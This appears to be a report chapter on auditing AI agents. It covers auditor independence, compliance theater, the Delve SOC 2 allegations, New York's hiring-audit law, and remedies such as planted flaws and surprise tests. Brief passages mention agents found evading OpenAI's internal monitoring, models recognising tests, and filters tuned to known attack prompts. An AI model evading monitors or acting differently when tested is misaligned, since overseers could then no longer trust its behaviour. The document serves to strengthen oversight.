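### The dispute over auditors' qualifications

Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests controls that it helped to design and issues a favourable report, which customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system.

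Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings, and says the requirements must remain affordable for smaller developers.

A second auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

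Both auditors sell the kind of work they want the rules to define, as Desai acknowledges in the article. Desai calls the joint offering with the AICPA a promising step, but Schellman was also the first firm that AIUC accredited. Strict qualification rules would bring established firms more business and keep some competitors out.

The objection is still sound because a reader can't judge an opinion without knowing who gave it, what they examined and who paid them. Auditors of financial statements have worked under independence rules for decades. Deciding who should qualify is harder. Desai says that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, that assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background is enough for every part of an AI system. Rules that admitted only accredited audit firms could exclude groups such as METR,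 whose researchers found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. But if technical skill were the only requirement, a developer could choose a friendly evaluator with no duty to report bad news.

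## When compliance documents replace real checks

A qualified auditor can still write a report without checking much. The payments company's auditor might read the payments policy, accept a signed statement that the payment service enforces it, and conclude "no exceptions noted". Customers would receive a document that looks like the result of a real audit. Producing audit documents without testing the claims in them is called compliance theater.

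One way to recognise this problem is to ask whether the report would have been different without the control. In this case, the policy, the signed statement and the conclusion would have been the same even if someone had switched off the check on receiving accounts.

### Theater, fraud, error and narrow scope

Theater is easy to confuse with three other things that can leave a customer misinformed.

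| | What the auditor of the payments company does | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance theater | Concludes that the block works after reading the policy | Nobody tested the block |
| Fraud | Records a refused test payment that nobody made | Someone knows the statement is false |
| Honest error | Tests a copy of the payment service without realising that its settings are stricter than the live ones | A correct repeat of the test would expose the mistake |
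| Sound audit of narrow scope | Tests the payment service and states that the supplier database and the clerk were out of scope | The conclusion goes no further than the tests |

An audit can be theater even if nobody intends to deceive and the block works. A sound audit with a narrow scope can also become theater later if the sales team shortens its findings to "independently audited" and leaves out the exclusions.

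In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how honest people can let compliance documents replace real checks. He wrote about the spread of auditing through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. He described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, a few people satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonization, the organisation reshapes its work around whatever auditors can measure.

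Both could happen at the payments company. A compliance officer might keep immaculate records on the agent while the engineers change its tools every week. Or the engineers might spend their time raising the share of staff who have completed AI training, because the auditor asks for that number, and never restrict access to account A.

Power also argued that outsiders can rarely observe whether an audit has worked, so they judge it by whether the auditor followed the proper procedure. This is an interpretation of how institutions behave, not an estimate of how many audits are rituals. But it fits the Nimrod safety case, which several parties handled before the aircraft was lost.

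### How it happens

A company can set the scope of an audit to exclude the risk. The payments company might commission an audit of the model and its instructions but leave out the supplier database, where the original agent could change bank details. The auditor could then run genuine tests and get good results on all of them without checking that access.

Some evidence is created only because an audit is coming. If the identity team is supposed to review the agent's permissions every month, someone might fill in six months of forms the afternoon before the auditor arrives. Backdating them would be fraud, which outside checkpoints could expose. If the forms are dated accurately, they show one hurried review instead of six monthly ones.

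Companies also commonly offer a policy document as proof of a control. For example, the approval rule for payments above £10,000 may be only a sentence copied from another company's policy. To check whether the system enforces the rule, the auditor can request a payment of £10,001 in a copy of the system.

Template conclusions are harder to judge, because audits of similar systems often have similar results. They become a problem when the default result is a pass. If the auditor's software fills in "unapproved payments were refused" for every client, only a failure takes extra work to record.

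A company that gets 200 attack prompts in advance could add a filter that recognises all of them, and the agent might still fail on the first reworded prompt.

The company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose one firm proposes to spend six weeks attacking the approval process, and another offers to review the policies in five days. The second is cheaper and less likely to find problems, so the company can choose it without asking for a favourable report. When compliance software vendors refer customers to audit firms, those firms also come to depend on the vendors for work. In August, the AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, was considering how technology and private equity affect its independence rules (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*).

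### The Delve affair

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of its customers, claiming that a public spreadsheet contained links to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that a document with links to "draft audit reports" had been public, but he called the other claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

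In March 2026, a former customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. Access reviews and logging, which an auditor of AI agents would depend on, are among the controls that Delve's process allegedly marked effective without evidence, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

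DeepDelver found the same sentence, about security software on staff devices, in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it counted in the leak. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a common template would produce the same repetition, and Delve accepts that it uses templates.

The 259 Type II reports are more troubling, because a Type II report is supposed to contain the results of the auditor's own tests. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had identical test procedures and conclusions. Each stated that the auditor couldn't test four controls because there had supposedly been no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles, no cyber incidents and no departing customers to trigger them. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its staff roles unchanged, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than 1 in 500,000. One of the four controls was that the company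 had cyber insurance, which an auditor can confirm by reading the policy, whether or not there has been an incident.

Delve replied on 20 March in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, and the two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests.

| Issue | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reaches the conclusions | Delve writes them and auditors sign | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve gives customers a draft report |
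| Similar reports | Delve copies them from its own template | Overlap is normal when companies adopt standard controls, and auditors supply the templates | The reports share text |
| Board minutes and forms | Delve supplies fabricated evidence | These are starting points that customers must review and change | Delve supplies the text |
| Audit firms | They are "certification mills" that approve anything | They are independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use | Delve offers its customers a network of auditors |

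Delve's best argument is that the leaked files were drafts. The identical conclusions may have been default text that auditors were meant to replace, and a comparison with the signed reports would show whether they replaced it. But Delve says that its process produces the draft report before the auditor's tests. If a draft contained test results, as DeepDelver's extracts do, someone wrote those results before the tests took place. An auditor could still have done the work properly afterwards, but a busy auditor has little incentive to do so when the draft already contains "no exceptions noted".

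DeepDelver is also an interested party. The author admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to its own customers. That experience gives the author first-hand knowledge of how the documents spread, but also a reason to put the blame on Delve.

Kaushik later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation involved in auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had become a customer under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect whether the conclusions in the files were written before the tests were done.

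By April, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Both founders deny fraud, and neither the removal nor the repeat audits prove that fraud occurred.

*Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), from Delve customer Scape, states that the company's controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the open question is whether anyone had properly verified them. A company can have good controls and a worthless report about them, but its customers can't tell this from the report.

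### Why one report is not enough

Accountants were worried about SOC 2 before DeepDelver's analysis appeared. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors, some of which promised results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't sign a SOC 2 report themselves, so they send clients to accounting firms, often small ones. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman said you could compare any five reports from some providers and find that only the client's logo differed. The article also warned that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on the client's word.

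The people quoted perform these examinations for a living and are losing business to cheaper competitors, so they have a financial interest in making the complaint. They also concede that the software has advantages, such as pulling evidence directly from a client's systems instead of having the client send dozens of screenshots.

In May, the AICPA gave new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one engagement's file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers will probably need to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures suggest that the firm didn't respond to each client's risks. Reviewers call such work "nonconforming", and the firm may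 have to change its quality controls or have outsiders review completed engagements.

Comparing reports is the right way to catch template conclusions, because each report can look reasonable alone. "No customers left during the period" stands out only when it appears in 259 reports. A customer of the payments company sees only one report, so the peer reviewers have to make the comparison.

Auditors should rarely accept the same default conclusion for AI agents when they could run a test themselves. If an agent attempted no unapproved payments during the year, for example, an auditor could test the block with a £1 request. The default conclusion would be especially tempting here because most companies might see no such attempts in most years.

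### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a test of what happens when a government requires audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that substantially help them choose whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

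impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months, and points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

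That discretion makes the low numbers hard to interpret. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common threshold for suspecting discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

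The state comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's own review of 32 companies had found one possible violation, but the comptroller's auditors found 17 when they reviewed the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had particular trouble noticing violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement from the comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

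Even a published audit may be weak evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data among the problems they met. They sell software for these audits, but they also collected and analysed audits done under the law.

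A similar mandate for claims that an agent cannot perform prohibited actions would have the same problem. If companies could decide for themselves whether their software was an "agent", the riskiest companies might never appear in the records. Requiring companies that consider themselves exempt to sign a short statement saying so would at least give a regulator something to check.

### What would make audits harder to fake

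The best remedy is for auditors to run the control themselves. This takes access and skill, and it covers only the routes they try. But if the auditor had first changed a supplier's bank details, running the control would have exposed the flaw in the original payments system within minutes.

Auditors can also test monitoring by planting violations and seeing whether anyone responds. Companies can use planted flaws to test red teams, and an oversight body could test auditors the same way. It could give several audit firms copies of a payments system with the same ten flaws and publish how many each firm found. Customers would learn more from those results than from a list of the firms' qualifications.

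Surprise tests make it harder for a company to prepare for a known list or tidy up the evidence. The company still has to agree to them in principle, and someone there must know enough to prevent a test from causing a false alarm at the bank. Even when the staff don't expect a test, the model may recognise it from its contents.

Accreditation can keep out people who lack basic competence, and the White House accord would benefit from some accreditation rules. But in March Delve described its audit firms as accredited, and within weeks it was removing some for failing to meet its standards. Accreditation is more useful when someone regularly re-examines the firms' work, as the AICPA's peer reviewers are now supposed to do.

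Liability gives companies a reason to care whether their statements are true. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualized images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. According to Robinson (2026) in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. If courts accept this approach, a company that tells consumers its agent "cannot" do something could be sued over that claim. But lawsuits come after the harm, and some companies will respond by making vaguer claims instead of testing more.

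According to Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, an accountant can also be liable for false claims that a third party makes on their behalf, if they have endorsed those claims by action or omission. An audit firm that takes referrals from a vendor promising guaranteed results should therefore read the vendor's advertising.

Publishing the scope and exclusions is the easiest remedy. A reader who sees "supplier database: not examined" knows what to ask next. SOC 2 reports don't currently do this for the public, because they are restricted to readers who know enough about the system. The AICPA is consulting on changes to how companies describe their systems in these reports, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. Separate proposals would add points for auditors to consider on AI, including model monitoring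 and prompt manipulation. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that these would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The payments company's customers should ask now, rather than wait for these changes, whether the audit covered every system that can change a bank account.

### The case for paperwork

Documents are still useful. An auditor can't test a policy that nobody has written down, or notice an unapproved tool without an inventory of approved ones. Writing a procedure down also forces people to decide how it should work. The payments company might not discover that nobody had decided who approves a change of bank details until someone tried to describe the procedure.

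Cost is a more serious objection. DeepDelver's company received an opening quote of $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually paid $6,000 for a package that also included a second certification and a penetration test. A startup with five employees may be unable to afford much more, and if large customers insist on expensive audits, they will buy only from large suppliers. Software vendors reasonably say that their tools make SOC 2 accessible to small firms.

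The most informative checks are often cheap. A small company can let a customer's engineer watch it request a £1 payment to an unapproved account, and can hand over the bank's list of credentials for the account it pays from. This would take an afternoon and give better evidence about the agent than a year of board minutes. If the company can't afford to search for every other way the agent could make such a payment, it can still describe exactly what it tested and tell customers that the payment service refused those requests, rather than that the agent "cannot" pay anyone else.
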